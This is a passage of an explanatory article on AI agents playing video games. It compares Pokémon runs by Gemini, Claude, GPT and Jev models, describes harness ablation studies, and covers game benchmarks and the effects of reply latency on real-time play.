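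Mistakes also do little lasting damage. If every creature on the team faints, the player loses half their money and returns to a Pokémon Center, where the creatures recover, but keeps all badges and items. An agent can therefore fail hundreds of times and still finish. The Safari Zone is a partial exception, because each visit costs money and ends after 500 steps, so a player who fails too often can run out of money. Google reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro needed 17 visits in its first run to get the two moves it had to find there, and five in its second.

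### Who finished, and with what help

| Finished | Model and game | Reported length | Help beyond the plain screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue | 813 hours, 106,505 steps | Map and other game data as text, two specialised helpers and a critic; the harness changed during the run |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue | 406.5 hours | The final version of the same harness |
| 2025 | GPT-5, Red | 6,470 steps | More than Claude's harness gave |
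| Late 2025 | GPT-5.1, Crystal | 108 hours, 9,454 steps | A "fairly minimal" harness, by one viewer's description |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, Crystal | — | The Gemini Plays Pokémon harness |
| About March 2026 | Gemini, Blue | — | Python scripts for finding routes, but no minimap or ready-made helpers |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, Red | — | Marked walkable tiles, notes, a zoom tool and saved screenshots |
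| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, FireRed | Not published | No maps, navigation aids or extra game data |

Joel Zhang started the first Gemini run on 28 March 2025 and changed the harness whenever the model ran into difficulties. Victory Road, the last cave, has four puzzles in which the player pushes boulders onto switches. Gemini solved two of them unaided but made slow progress on the others, so Zhang added a second instance of Gemini with a prompt that explained how boulders move. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (Bradshaw, 2025) quotes the stream's page, where Zhang said that because the project was still in development, such interventions were not cheating.

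Joel Zhang removed the screenshots for part of the game, and Gemini played about as well from text alone. Its win is therefore evidence about planning with an accurate map, and gives little indication of whether it could read the screen.

Joel Zhang kept the harness fixed during the second run. According to *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), the project's own description, the run began on 17 May and restarted on 22 May so that viewers could watch it alongside a new Claude run. It took half as long as the first run, even though the agent also went through a difficult optional dungeon. The finished harness probably helped, but the second run also used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and a different prompt. Zhang had also designed the harness around the difficulties of the first run, in the same game, so a good result in an unfamiliar game would have been stronger evidence that the design works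 in general.

Finishing the game depended on the model as well as the harness. When Google ran the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same harness, it made much slower progress and often failed to find even simple routes.

OpenAI's models needed far fewer steps. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reports that GPT-5 easily beat the time of OpenAI's earlier o3, relying on one very strong Pokémon and neglecting the other five. GPT-5.1 then took about three times as long as a person would to finish Crystal, according to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* (2025). The same post lists the tools that made such results possible, including a minimap that fills in as the agent explores, a navigator and the ability to place markers on the map.

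In late 2025, Joel Zhang raced two Gemini models through Pokémon Crystal. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with "Operation Zombie Phoenix"*, Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and beat the Champion and a hidden final opponent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro won only four badges. The article estimates that Gemini 3 Pro was at least twice as fast and possibly eight times as fast. Both figures are extrapolations because Gemini 2.5 Pro never finished the game.

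### Why Claude took a year longer

Claude's first attempts went badly. According to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed an overlay to interpret the picture and had to work out its position again after every move. In spring 2025, Gemini was further into the game after about 68,000 actions than Claude 3.7 Sonnet was after about 215,000. Bradshaw warned against reading much into this comparison, because Gemini's harness supplied more detailed labels and a text minimap. The next four Claude models, from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, got no further in the story than 3.7 Sonnet had.

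Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both won all eight badges but got stuck in Victory Road. Opus 4.7 finished Red in May 2026. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026), written by a friend of Bradshaw's, describes this in detail. Hershey had given Opus 4.7 two new tools, one to enlarge part of the screen and one to save screenshots for later. By then the harness no longer provided some of its earlier help, including hints for understanding the graphics and a second instance of Claude that criticised the play.

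About two months earlier, Gemini had finished Blue for the first time with a harness that the same post describes as comparable to Claude's. Gemini's first win with any harness came a year before Claude's, but the extra support in Joel Zhang's first harness probably accounts for much of the difference between the two gaps.

Fable 5 had less help than any other model in the table. Anthropic published a time-lapse video of its run through FireRed but did not publish the harness or the number of steps, hours or attempts. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (July 2026), the independent developer qingze described an attempt to reproduce the result with a new harness and a Chinese fan translation of FireRed. At each step the model received one screenshot and its own notes, and could press the eight buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 steps it replaced its history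 with a summary.

| Milestone in qingze's run | Step | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| First creature, and a win in the first battle | 72 | $1.58 |
| Parcel delivered to Professor Oak | 278 | $7.24 |
| Trainers in Viridian Forest beaten | 679 | $21.85 |
| Arrival in Pewter City | 1,381 | $50.14 |
| First badge | 1,785 | $65.40 |
| End of the run, on the way to Mt. Moon | 2,000 | $73.50 |

The run supports the first part of Anthropic's claim, but it ended long before the caves and buildings that stopped earlier models. qingze estimates that a full game would take tens of thousands of steps and cost a low four-figure sum, based on the game's own clock, which advanced only 19 minutes in 2,000 steps. At that rate, 25 hours of play would take about 158,000 steps and cost about $5,800. At the pace of the first badge, however, all eight would take about 14,000 steps and cost about $520. The clock's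 slow advance also casts doubt on the claim that the game never paused, since the run lasted 6 hours and 45 minutes.

Other agents have since finished the game. In September 2026, a developer reported that Jev, a model that picks actions from a list, had beaten Pokémon Red in under a week, with guidance from Claude Opus 5 when it got stuck (Downing, 2026, *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*).

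### Weeks in one building

Progress in these runs is very uneven. Opus 4.5 took about 29,000 steps to reach Silph Co., an eleven-floor office building, and more than 50,000 to get through it. The Safari Zone, which viewers had feared, took only 8,000, but a mansion on Cinnabar Island, where switches open and close barriers, took 112,000. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* (2026) reports that the model was in Victory Road at 230,000 steps. By then, it had spent about 70% of its steps in Silph Co. and the mansion. At the pace of its first 49,000 steps, the whole run would have taken around two months of continuous play.

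Long delays often had small causes. To get through Silph Co., the player needs a Card Key that lies on the ground. The harness labelled such objects, but Opus 4.5 treated them as worthless or mistook the key for a minor character. It searched the same floors for weeks before picking up the key for no obvious reason. At a gym earlier in the game, it spent about four days and 8,000 steps walking around the building and even tried to cut through the roof, although the tree it needed to cut down was in plain view. It gave up, completed a different part of the game, and found the tree almost immediately when it returned more than 13,000 steps later.

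*Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* connects such episodes to the model's current goal. When Opus 4.5 was near the place where it expected to find something, it was more likely to overlook other objects and to report seeing what it was looking for. In one underground hideout, it repeatedly mistook a grey wall for an elevator. It could identify the same kinds of objects correctly at other times, so poor visual recognition does not fully explain these errors.

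Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road after 30,000 steps, compared with roughly 200,000 for Opus 4.5, and then stayed there for months. According to the post on Claude's win, the model could not see the switches on the floor, but a viewer disagreed in a comment. The viewer wrote that Opus 4.6 often noticed that one tile looked different but dismissed it as an item or a decoration. The viewer added that it once wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles, and then deleted the note while tidying its files. If the viewer is right, better vision alone would not have solved the problem.

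Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble with what Google calls "topological traps", mazes where the goal seems close but can only be reached by a long detour. The agent kept trying the direct route. But its route-finding helper solved one of these mazes on the first try when given the whole problem at once with a fairly short context, which suggests that the long history of failed moves was part of the difficulty.

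### False beliefs and apparent panic

An agent that relies on notes also preserves its mistakes in them. In FireRed, the player has to bring tea to a thirsty guard. In Red and Blue, which have no tea, any drink from a vending machine will do. Gemini 2.5 Pro confused the games and spent many hours looking for tea in Blue. Google calls it "context poisoning" when a false statement gets into the agent's goals and summaries. Every later step then starts from the same error, and the agent may repeat a hopeless plan, such as walking in and out of a house to try to get a guard to move. The second instance of Gemini was supposed to catch mistakes, but it sometimes introduced them.

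Joel Zhang tried to prevent this in the second run by telling the model to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew. The model avoided several of the earlier confusions, but Google thinks the instruction may also have kept it from using correct knowledge.

The apparent panic began when Gemini's team was weak. The model's reasoning then repeatedly mentioned the need to heal the team or leave the dungeon immediately. During these stretches it sometimes stopped using its route-finding helper completely, often enough that viewers learned to recognise the behaviour. Google says only that the behaviour appears to correlate with worse reasoning. The weak team may not be the cause, because teams tend to be weak at the end of long dungeons, when the agent also has a long history to process. Gemini sometimes deliberately let its whole team faint to return to a Pokémon Center.

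Several Claude models similarly used the move Dig to escape from caves when they were stuck, which in Victory Road also reset the boulder puzzles. Opus 4.7 never had that option, because no creature on its team could learn Dig when it found the item that teaches the move, and it later threw the item away to make room. One viewer considers this lucky. Another thinks Dig would only have wasted time, because Opus 4.7 had written down its solutions and could repeat them.

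The agents also recovered well from some setbacks. On one road in Blue, the slope pushes the player south, and Gemini got trapped on a tile because moving off it required pressing buttons faster than the harness allowed. After four hours, it escaped by using Fly, a move that carries the player to another town. Because the harness had caused the problem, Gemini could not have found the solution in a walkthrough. In another run, Gemini lost to the second Gym Leader and then spent over 24 hours training two Pokémon that were strong against her team. Opus 4.5 left the Safari Zone without an item it would need much later, but realised this after the mansion and used its notes to go straight back.

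### Which of these problems remain?

*A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* reports that Opus 4.7 got out of loops faster than earlier Claude models and was less likely to see things that were not there. It still needed nearly a day to realize it should keep pushing one boulder to the left, although its notes and screenshots both showed a switch in that direction. In Silph Co., it mistook a door for a conveyor belt and did not work out where to use the Card Key until a later visit.

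Its willingness to try something else also had a drawback. It often left a cave it could have finished, did part of another task, and then came back. It left one dark tunnel to get a move that lights up the cave, even though the harness already marked the walkable tiles.

qingze's logs show milder versions of the older problems in Fable 5. The model tested walls that it had already tested, took detours and reread menus. About 39% of its steps before the first badge came between beating the trainers in Viridian Forest and reaching the next city, though it spent some of that time catching a Pikachu. When its strongest creature was running out of moves, it did not show anything like Gemini's panic. It wrote a plan to avoid all battles until it reached a Pokémon Center. That situation was much less serious than the end of a long dungeon, however, and Anthropic has not published logs from the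 later parts of its own run.

False notes may have become less common partly because developers now warn models about them. qingze's prompt describes the model's notes as guesses. This rule dates from a test in which a small local model wrote that all movement had failed, then treated the note as true for more than 1,800 steps.

### What does a finished game prove?

A finished run shows that a particular model with a particular harness can complete the game. It is much weaker evidence of how reliably the model would do so again, especially when the number of attempts is unknown, as with Fable 5.

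An unfinished run is also hard to interpret because it may not be a failure. Opus 4.5's run ended when Hershey switched to Opus 4.6, about two weeks after Opus 4.5 entered Victory Road. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* predicted that it would eventually win because it never gave up. Whether a model finishes therefore depends partly on how long someone pays for it to play, and a win partly measures the ability to continue for months after a person would have quit.

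The lengths of runs are also hard to compare, because models send different numbers of button presses per step. Opus 4.7 could send longer sequences of presses than its predecessors, and one viewer suspects that it needed more presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress, though it took fewer steps. In qingze's harness, which recommends one to five presses per step, Fable 5 averaged 3.3, while Opus 4.8 never sent more than three. Google recommends looking at time and cost alongside the number of actions, but time also depends on how fast a company serves its model.

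A fair comparison would run every model several times in the same harness. Nobody has done this for full games, mainly because of the cost, and the developers of the three main streams each have free access to only one company's models. It is therefore unclear whether Opus 4.6 would have finished with Opus 4.7's tools. *Research Notes* (2025) describes running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on Red with Hershey's basic harness, and it also stresses how much the outcome depends on the tools.

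The models also started with knowledge of the game. At step 78 of qingze's run, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its rival would choose Charmander, that a battle would follow and that it should then collect Oak's Parcel in the next city. The game first mentioned the parcel 141 steps later. The notes also used the English names of towns and characters, although the screen was in Chinese. Fable 5 drew on this knowledge even though the prompt included an instruction not to rely on its memory of Pokémon. The knowledge could have come from ordinary web pages or from deliberate training on the game, and qingze cannot tell which.

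Such knowledge helps most with the overall route. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* attributes Gemini's early lead over Claude to a memorised route out of one city, though Gemini's minimap must have helped too. The post finds little sign that models remember solutions to individual puzzles, and their long stalls support this. Because models already know something about the game, their failures are more informative than their successes. Opus 4.5 knew the plot of Red and still walked past the Card Key for weeks, so ignorance of the game cannot explain that failure. Fable 5's success in FireRed, however, could owe a good deal to what it remembered.

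qingze tried to separate memory from skill by running Fable 5 on a Chinese version of Crystal, which the model seemed to know in less detail. It made sensible notes about the terrain but failed to cross one of the first roads in 763 steps, during which the game restarted from the beginning three times. In FireRed it had delivered the parcel by step 278. The difference fits the explanation that it was following a remembered route, but the two games also have different maps and graphics, and the Crystal run was short and interrupted. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro both finished Crystal with other harnesses, so the game itself is not out of reach for a model of this kind.

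## How much of a score comes from the harness?

In most of the full Pokémon runs, the model and the harness changed together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. A controlled comparison holds one fixed and changes the other. Such comparisons on games suggest that the harness can determine whether a model makes any progress. They also show that the same help can greatly improve one model's play and make no difference to another's.

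### Perception and memory in lmgame-Bench

*lmgame-Bench* (Hu et al., ICLR 2026), the benchmark with switchable modules, uses the platform game Super Mario Bros., the courtroom drama Ace Attorney, and the puzzle games Tetris, 2048, Candy Crush and Sokoban. In Candy Crush, the player has a limited number of moves to line up matching sweets. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle like Boxoban.

The perception module describes the screen in text. For the four puzzle games, it reads the position of each object from the game's data and lists it, as in "Box at (2,3)". For the other two games, OpenAI's o3 describes the picture. The memory module supplies recent states and actions, as well as lessons o3 has drawn from earlier mistakes. A third module controls whether the model reasons at length before it acts.

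The 13 models date from 2024 and early 2025. Three accept only text, so they could not play from screenshots. The table gives averages for the other ten, with the perception and memory modules either both off or both on.

| Game | Random play | Ten models, modules off | Ten models, modules on | o3, modules on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 8 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 987 | 1,408 | 1,697 | 3,445 |
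| Tetris | 10.2 | 15.5 | 21.1 | 42 |
| 2048 | 100 | 96 | 114 | 128 |
| Candy Crush | 117 | 92 | 309 | 647 |
| Ace Attorney | 0 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 16 |

The models did no better than random play in 24 of the 60 combinations of model and game with the modules off, and in eight with them on. A model can beat random play without playing well, however. Llama 4 Maverick did so in Tetris, scoring 10.3 points against 10.2 for random play.

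The modules raised scores significantly in every game except Super Mario Bros., where four of the ten models did worse with them. Hu and colleagues describe models that correctly planned to jump over a pipe but misjudged how long to hold the button. The models received only one picture after each action, and a picture of the character in mid-air did not show how high the jump had been, so describing it in words would not have helped.

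To see what each module contributed, Hu and colleagues tested six models on two of the games with one module at a time. The next table gives separate averages for the three models that reasoned at length (o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and the three that did not (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick).

| Game and models | Neither module | Memory only | Perception only | Both |
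|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, reasoning models | 0.8 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Sokoban, other models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2048, reasoning models | 111 | 113 | 117 | 117 |
| 2048, other models | 58 | 103 | 71 | 107 |

In Sokoban, the reasoning models could plan much better once they knew where the boxes were. The other models got the same positions and still solved nothing, so poor vision was not their only problem. In 2048, memory nearly doubled the weaker models' scores, but only to about the level of random play. They may have done so badly without it because they kept repeating useless moves. The lessons in the memory module came from o3, a much stronger player, so some of the improvement may reflect o3's ability rather than memory itself. Each score is an average of only three runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

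These results also show why nobody can simply divide a score between the model and the harness. In Sokoban, GPT-4o scored 0 with or without the modules, while o3 scored 2 without them and 8 with them. If a researcher starts with GPT-4o alone and adds the modules first, the score doesn't change, and switching to o3 then gains 8 points. This order credits the whole gain to the model. If the researcher switches to o3 first, the score rises by 2 points, and adding the modules then gains 6, which credits three quarters of the gain to the harness. Both calculations are correct, because the modules and the better model together add more than the sum of their separate gains.

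The wording of the instructions is also part of the harness. Hu and colleagues found that switching between carefully written prompts could change scores by more than their normal variation. Optimising the prompts with a program reduced the variation between prompts by 34% to 64% in the game 2048. A harness can also remove an advantage that some models have. In Ace Attorney, the models whose answers most resembled fan transcripts of the game tended to score best, but this pattern disappeared when Hu and colleagues hid the names, rephrased the text and required the models to reason.

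### The PokéAgent Challenge

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition held at the AI conference NeurIPS in 2025. In its role-playing track, agents had to play Pokémon Emerald from the beginning until they beat the first Gym Leader. The organisers ranked entries by how many of 15 milestones they reached, and ranked those that reached all 15 by time, with the number of actions as a tie-breaker. An action was one output from the agent, however many button presses it contained. The game kept running while agents were generating their next action, so slow models lost time.

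Six of the 22 teams with valid entries reached all the milestones. The table shows four of them beside the organisers' best agent and two human baselines.

| Player | Method | Time to the first badge |
|---|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | — | 18 minutes |
| Heatz (first place) | Programs written by a language model, then reinforcement learning | 40 minutes |
| Hamburg PokéRunners (second) | Reinforcement learning | 1 hour 15 minutes |
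| Average human player | — | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Anthonys (third) | Language model with a route-finding program and separate prompts for seven phases of the game | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| Deepest (fifth) | Gemini 2.5 Flash with route-finding, memory and a guidebook | 2 hours 4 minutes |
| Organisers' best agent | Gemini 3 Flash with the organisers' harness | 2 hours 24 minutes on average |

The winning entry is hard to divide into model and harness. A language model split the route into subgoals and wrote a program for each. The entry's author, Junik Bae, then trained neural networks to imitate these programs and improved the networks by reinforcement learning. The trained networks found shorter routes and skipped unnecessary battles. Language models also did worse than specialist agents in the competition's other track, where agents fought each other in Pokémon battles. Their harness could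 search several turns ahead and use the model to judge the resulting positions, but the winners used reinforcement learning and a conventional search program.

Two comparisons in the role-playing track come closer to separating the model from the harness. With no harness, leading models of the time completed almost none of the route. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations. General programming agents such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI had tools for reading the game's state, pressing buttons and finding paths, but they also struggled and often misjudged how far they had got. The same underlying models succeeded in the organisers' harness, which added lasting memory and a route plan, and used separate instances of the model to fight battles, work out why the agent was stuck and check whether it had met its goals. Route-finding was therefore not enough,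 but so many parts changed at once that it is unclear which of them mattered most.

The organisers also ran five models in the same harness, and Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached every milestone too, but its runs took from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes and cost three to four times as much as those with the Gemini models. So the harness made finishing possible, while the choice of model changed the time by a factor of roughly three to nine. Some of that gap reflects how quickly each model replied. Run times also varied with the same model and setup, and Claude's slowest run took more than three times as long as its fastest.

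A good harness could also make up for an older model. Deepest's entry used Gemini 2.5 Flash but finished about 20 minutes faster than the organisers' average with the newer Gemini 3 Flash. It needed only 649 actions, compared with 1,608 for Heatz. Its guidebook may be part of the reason, since it recommended a first Pokémon that is strong against the Gym Leader and included pictures of important buildings. More information did not always help. The organisers removed a tool that let their agent search Pokémon wikis, because the agent sometimes found contradictory advice or followed instructions for a different version of the game.

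Karten and colleagues conclude that agents need a harness with modules for perception, memory, planning and action to make any progress. That was fair for the models they tested, but Fable 5 has since finished FireRed with a minimal harness.

### Removing layers of memory in Slay the Spire 2

*AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more finely controlled experiment. Its agent plays Slay the Spire 2, in which the player fights battles with a deck of cards, adds cards along the way and starts again after dying. The game has 11 difficulty levels, and its developer says people win 16% of their games at the easiest one.

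The agent never receives a transcript of its earlier decisions. For each new decision, the harness writes a fresh prompt of about 5,000 tokens from up to five layers:

- fixed instructions
- the format and legal actions for this type of decision
- facts about the relevant cards, items and enemies
- summaries of earlier games
- strategic advice that applies to the current situation

Because the layers are separate, the researchers can remove the summaries, for example, without changing the advice. They ran five versions with Gemini 3.1 Pro, for ten games each at the easiest level. A win scores 100, and a loss scores the floor number reached plus 17.3 for each main boss beaten. An agent that dies on floor 30 after beating one main boss therefore gets 47.3.

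| Version | Wins out of 10 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced prompt, no summaries or advice | 3 | 70.4 |
| Full prompt, no summaries or advice | 4 | 69.6 |
| Full prompt with advice written by people | 6 | 85.5 |
| Full prompt with advice filled into templates | 6 | 83.3 |
| Full prompt with advice written by people and summaries of earlier games | 6 | 82.1 |

Strategic advice appears to help, but the evidence is weak. If the first version and the versions with advice were equally good, a gap as large as that between three and six wins would still appear about 37% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a real rise in win rate from 30% to 60% would require about 42 games per version. At a typical 80 minutes per game, that would be 56 hours of play for each row of the table.

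The summaries of earlier games brought no extra wins, but the scores are uncertain enough that the summaries could have helped by about 15 points or hurt by about 22, so this result doesn't show that such memories are useless. In another test, the agent moved up a level after each win. Versions that could update their memory between games got as far as attempting levels 6 to 8, compared with levels 2 to 4 for versions that could not. This hints that memory matters more in harder games, although the highest level reached depends partly on luck.

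Help that suits one model may not suit another. Cheng and colleagues gave two other models the advice and summaries they had developed from Gemini's games. Qwen 3.6 27B's average score rose from 14.6 to 26.9, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 41.3 to 33.8. Neither model won any of its five games with or without the help. With so few games, DeepSeek's drop could be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a harness tuned for one model is fair for comparing several.

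Cheng and colleagues also ran two open-source agents that resend the whole history at each decision. With the same Gemini model, both lost all five games, and in one run the prompt grew to about 500,000 tokens. But these agents differed from Cheng and colleagues' harness in many other ways, and one often attempted illegal actions and died early. The results therefore do not show that a growing transcript causes defeat. Cheng and colleagues suggest testing a growing transcript inside their own harness.

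Even their reduced version relies heavily on its harness. The harness describes the game in text, and the main model makes a median of only 67 decisions per game. Simple rules or a faster model with less information make roughly 500 others. Further changes to such a harness can make a large difference. *AlphaDefect* (2026) cites a project called DemoEvolve that used recordings of human play to revise an agent's harness. The average floor the agent reached rose from 18.2 to 28.8 in games that the developers had not used for the revisions.

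### When the software does most of the work

Jev's run through Pokémon Red in September 2026 is an extreme case. Jev is a decision model. It returns one of the options it is given, or a probability for each, and writes no explanation or plan (Zinner, 2026, *When to Use Jev (and Other Decision Models)*).

Jev finished the game for $1.65, while Fable 5 cost $65.40 to reach only the first badge in qingze's run. The two models had very different jobs, however. Jev's harness read the game's memory, found the paths and supplied a walkthrough, so Jev only had to choose from a short list of sensible actions, and Claude Opus 5 stepped in when Jev got stuck. When Jev had to choose the buttons directly, it could not leave the first town. The project's page, Mathiesen's *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, openly acknowledges the help, joking that Jev knew where to go next only because it had a guide.

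The same model thus either made almost no progress or finished the game, depending on the harness. Replacing Jev with a program that picks options at random would test how much Jev's choices contributed to the victory. If that program also finished the game, the victory would be no evidence of Jev's ability.

An agent can still choose badly when its harness prepares the facts for it. *Jev is the 🐠 at the poker table* (backnotprop, 2026) tested Jev on poker, with a program calculating the odds and the strength of Jev's hand in advance. In one situation, Jev held a straight and was told the opponent's exact cards, which made a flush, a better hand. All five times, Jev answered that it was ahead and bet everything. This is only one situation, but it shows that Jev could fail to compare two hands correctly even when it had been given the information it needed.

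### Should models play without help?

VideoGameBench (Zhang et al.) restricts models to raw frames and a scratchpad so that it measures the model rather than the software around it. Jev's run shows that when a harness finds the route and lists the sensible moves, finishing the game may reflect the programmer's work more than the model's ability. A walkthrough for Pokémon Red is also no use in another game, whereas people value a general model because it can attempt tasks that nobody has prepared for it. And if every model gets the same minimal harness, a developer cannot raise a score simply by adding tools.

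Supporters of assisted tests reply that nobody uses a bare model for long tasks. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) points out that a model needs a harness, such as Claude Code, to run commands and keep track of a task over many steps. A test that bans notes and tools may therefore understate what people can do with the model. It may also hide differences between models. In Sokoban, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-4o all scored zero without the modules. With them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 each scored 2.3, while GPT-4o still scored zero.

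The two sides are closer than they seem, because a model cannot play without some harness. Even VideoGameBench gives hints about the controls. In practice, they disagree about which kinds of help to allow. Notes, a zoom tool and the ability to run code are useful in almost any game and in ordinary work. A walkthrough or a list of sensible moves works for only one game, and someone who knows that game has to prepare it.

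How much a score reflects the model's ability also depends on who builds the harness. In *Self-Harness* (2026), models proposed changes to their own harnesses after studying records of their failures, and a test determined which changes were kept. Success rates rose in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, which covered programming and other computer tasks rather than games. If a model writes its own route-finder during a game, the score is a fair sign of its ability. But as *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* notes, small or specialised models need a separate coding model to improve their harness, and then some of the credit belongs to the coding model.

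The right test depends on what the researcher wants to know.

| Test | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Several models in the same minimal harness | How much can each model do with little more than the screen and the controls? |
| Several models in the same extensive harness | Which model makes the best use of this particular help? |
| One model with parts of the harness switched on and off | What is each part worth to this model? |
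| Each model in the best harness anyone can build for it | What can people achieve with current models? |
| A random or very simple player in an extensive harness | How much of the game does the harness play by itself? |

The fourth test would be most useful to a company that plans to spend months preparing an agent for one job, and the first to someone who wants to know how a model will cope with an unfamiliar task. Hu and colleagues publish separate leaderboards for results with and without their harness. Karten and colleagues recommend describing every system by the information it receives, its tools, its memory, how it gets feedback and any extra training. Such descriptions are still needed for newer models, since even GPT-5.6 Sol did substantially worse on *GameWorld* with a minimal harness.

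## What happens when the game does not wait for the model?

Pokémon waits for a slow model, but most action games keep running. In a game that runs at 60 frames a second, a model that takes five seconds to reply acts on a picture 300 frames old. If the picture showed an enemy walking towards Mario, the model's jump comes long after the collision.

People also react late, but by much less than models do. ByteDance's *Lumine* (2025), which describes an agent trained to play in real time, puts human visual reaction time at roughly 200 to 250 milliseconds, or 12 to 15 frames.

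Sending several actions in one reply keeps the character moving, but the later actions are based on even older information. If a reply takes five seconds to generate and contains five seconds of actions, the first action is based on a picture that is five seconds old, and the last on a picture that is almost ten seconds old.

The memory and reasoning that a long game requires can also increase latency. Zhang and colleagues point out that replies take even longer when the harness adds earlier frames, actions and thoughts to the current picture. An agent that remembers more or reasons for longer may therefore make a better decision but act on it after the situation has changed.

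### Stopping the clock

Zhang and colleagues created VideoGameBench Lite to separate the effects of slow replies from those of poor decisions. It pauses the emulator until the model replies, then runs it only long enough to carry out the action. They tested five models on Doom II, Kirby's Dream Land and Link's Awakening, three games from the full benchmark.

The best score was 1.6% on the three-game version and 0.48% on the full benchmark of ten games. The difference comes only from averaging over fewer games, because Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the same milestone in both versions, the first in Kirby's Dream Land. The next table compares the same three games with and without the pause.

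| Model | Kirby's Dream Land, running | Kirby's Dream Land, paused | Three-game average, running | Three-game average, paused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 4.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 4.8% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 4.8% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The pause may have helped GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but each model played each version only once. Even if the pause made no difference, a model could fail without it and pass with it by chance up to a quarter of the time. Zhang and colleagues also report that every model played considerably better with the pause, even in Doom II, where none reached a milestone, but the scores are too coarse to confirm this.

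Latency was not the only obstacle. With unlimited time to think, all five models still scored zero in Doom II and Link's Awakening. In the three public games that never required quick reactions, the only milestone any model reached was in Pokémon Crystal, where GPT-4o got its first creature.

These results are much weaker evidence of how latency would affect a stronger model. Extra time gives almost no benefit to a model that cannot find the door out of the first room, but a model that could finish Kirby's Dream Land with the pause might fail almost immediately without it. Measuring the effect of latency therefore requires a model that can already play the paused game well.

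### Atari games without time pressure

*AtariBench*, published in November 2026, also pauses the emulator while the model replies. It uses 20 fast Atari games, and each model plays ten 30-second runs of each game. A reply contains between one and ten actions, each lasting a tenth of a second, so a run takes between 30 and 300 replies.

Even if the emulator pauses for as long as the model needs to reply, the game moves quickly between replies. In the shooter Assault, an enemy projectile appears and hits the player within about 0.2 seconds. A model that commits to ten actions can't respond to anything that happens during the next second.

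Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks among the general models, and random play came near the bottom. Specialist agents were available for 16 of the games and came first in 14. Slow replies cannot explain the specialists' lead, because the games paused while the models replied. But the specialists had practised the same games extensively, so the comparison does not show how quickly either kind of system would learn a new game.

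The general models often misjudged movement. To test this separately, the researchers took frames from ten of the games and wrote 20 questions about what a single frame showed, 20 about motion and 10 about the best next action. They asked each action question with both a short and a long prompt, and repeated every question five times.

| Model and reasoning effort | Single frame | Motion | Next action |
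|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 100% | 69% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4, low | 91% | 74% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4, high | 91% | 73% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, low | 61% | 65% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high | 65% | 72% | 67% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro could answer every question about a single frame but often could not identify which way something was moving. Some motion questions had only two possible answers, so 60% or 70% can be a poor score. In one game of Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, the ball was moving down and to the left, but the model described it as moving down and to the right and moved the paddle right five times.

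More reasoning did not reliably help on these questions or in the games, which weakens the idea that the models would play well if they had more time. In a sample of 100 failed turns by GPT-5.4, another model used as a judge attributed 66 to a wrong estimate of positions or movement and 15 to poor planning based on a mostly correct estimate.

Old frames caused some of the confusion. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, GPT-5.4 described a car as being to the chicken's right when it had already passed to the left. The researchers took 28 cases in which models had misjudged where things were and queried the models again. Eleven of the new replies contained such an error when the models had the full history, compared with three when they had only the current frame. A record of earlier play is essential for finding a staircase in NetHack, but in a fast game it can lead the model to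 describe an earlier frame as if it were the current one.

Limiting models to fewer actions per reply made surprisingly little difference to their scores. The researchers lowered the limit from ten actions to five or one for two models in four games. In seven of the eight combinations of model and game, neither lower limit changed the score significantly. The exception was Gemini 3 Flash in Breakout, which averaged 4.6 points with one action per reply and 3.7 with up to ten. With only ten runs per setting, the test could have missed smaller effects.

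### Writing a program that plays

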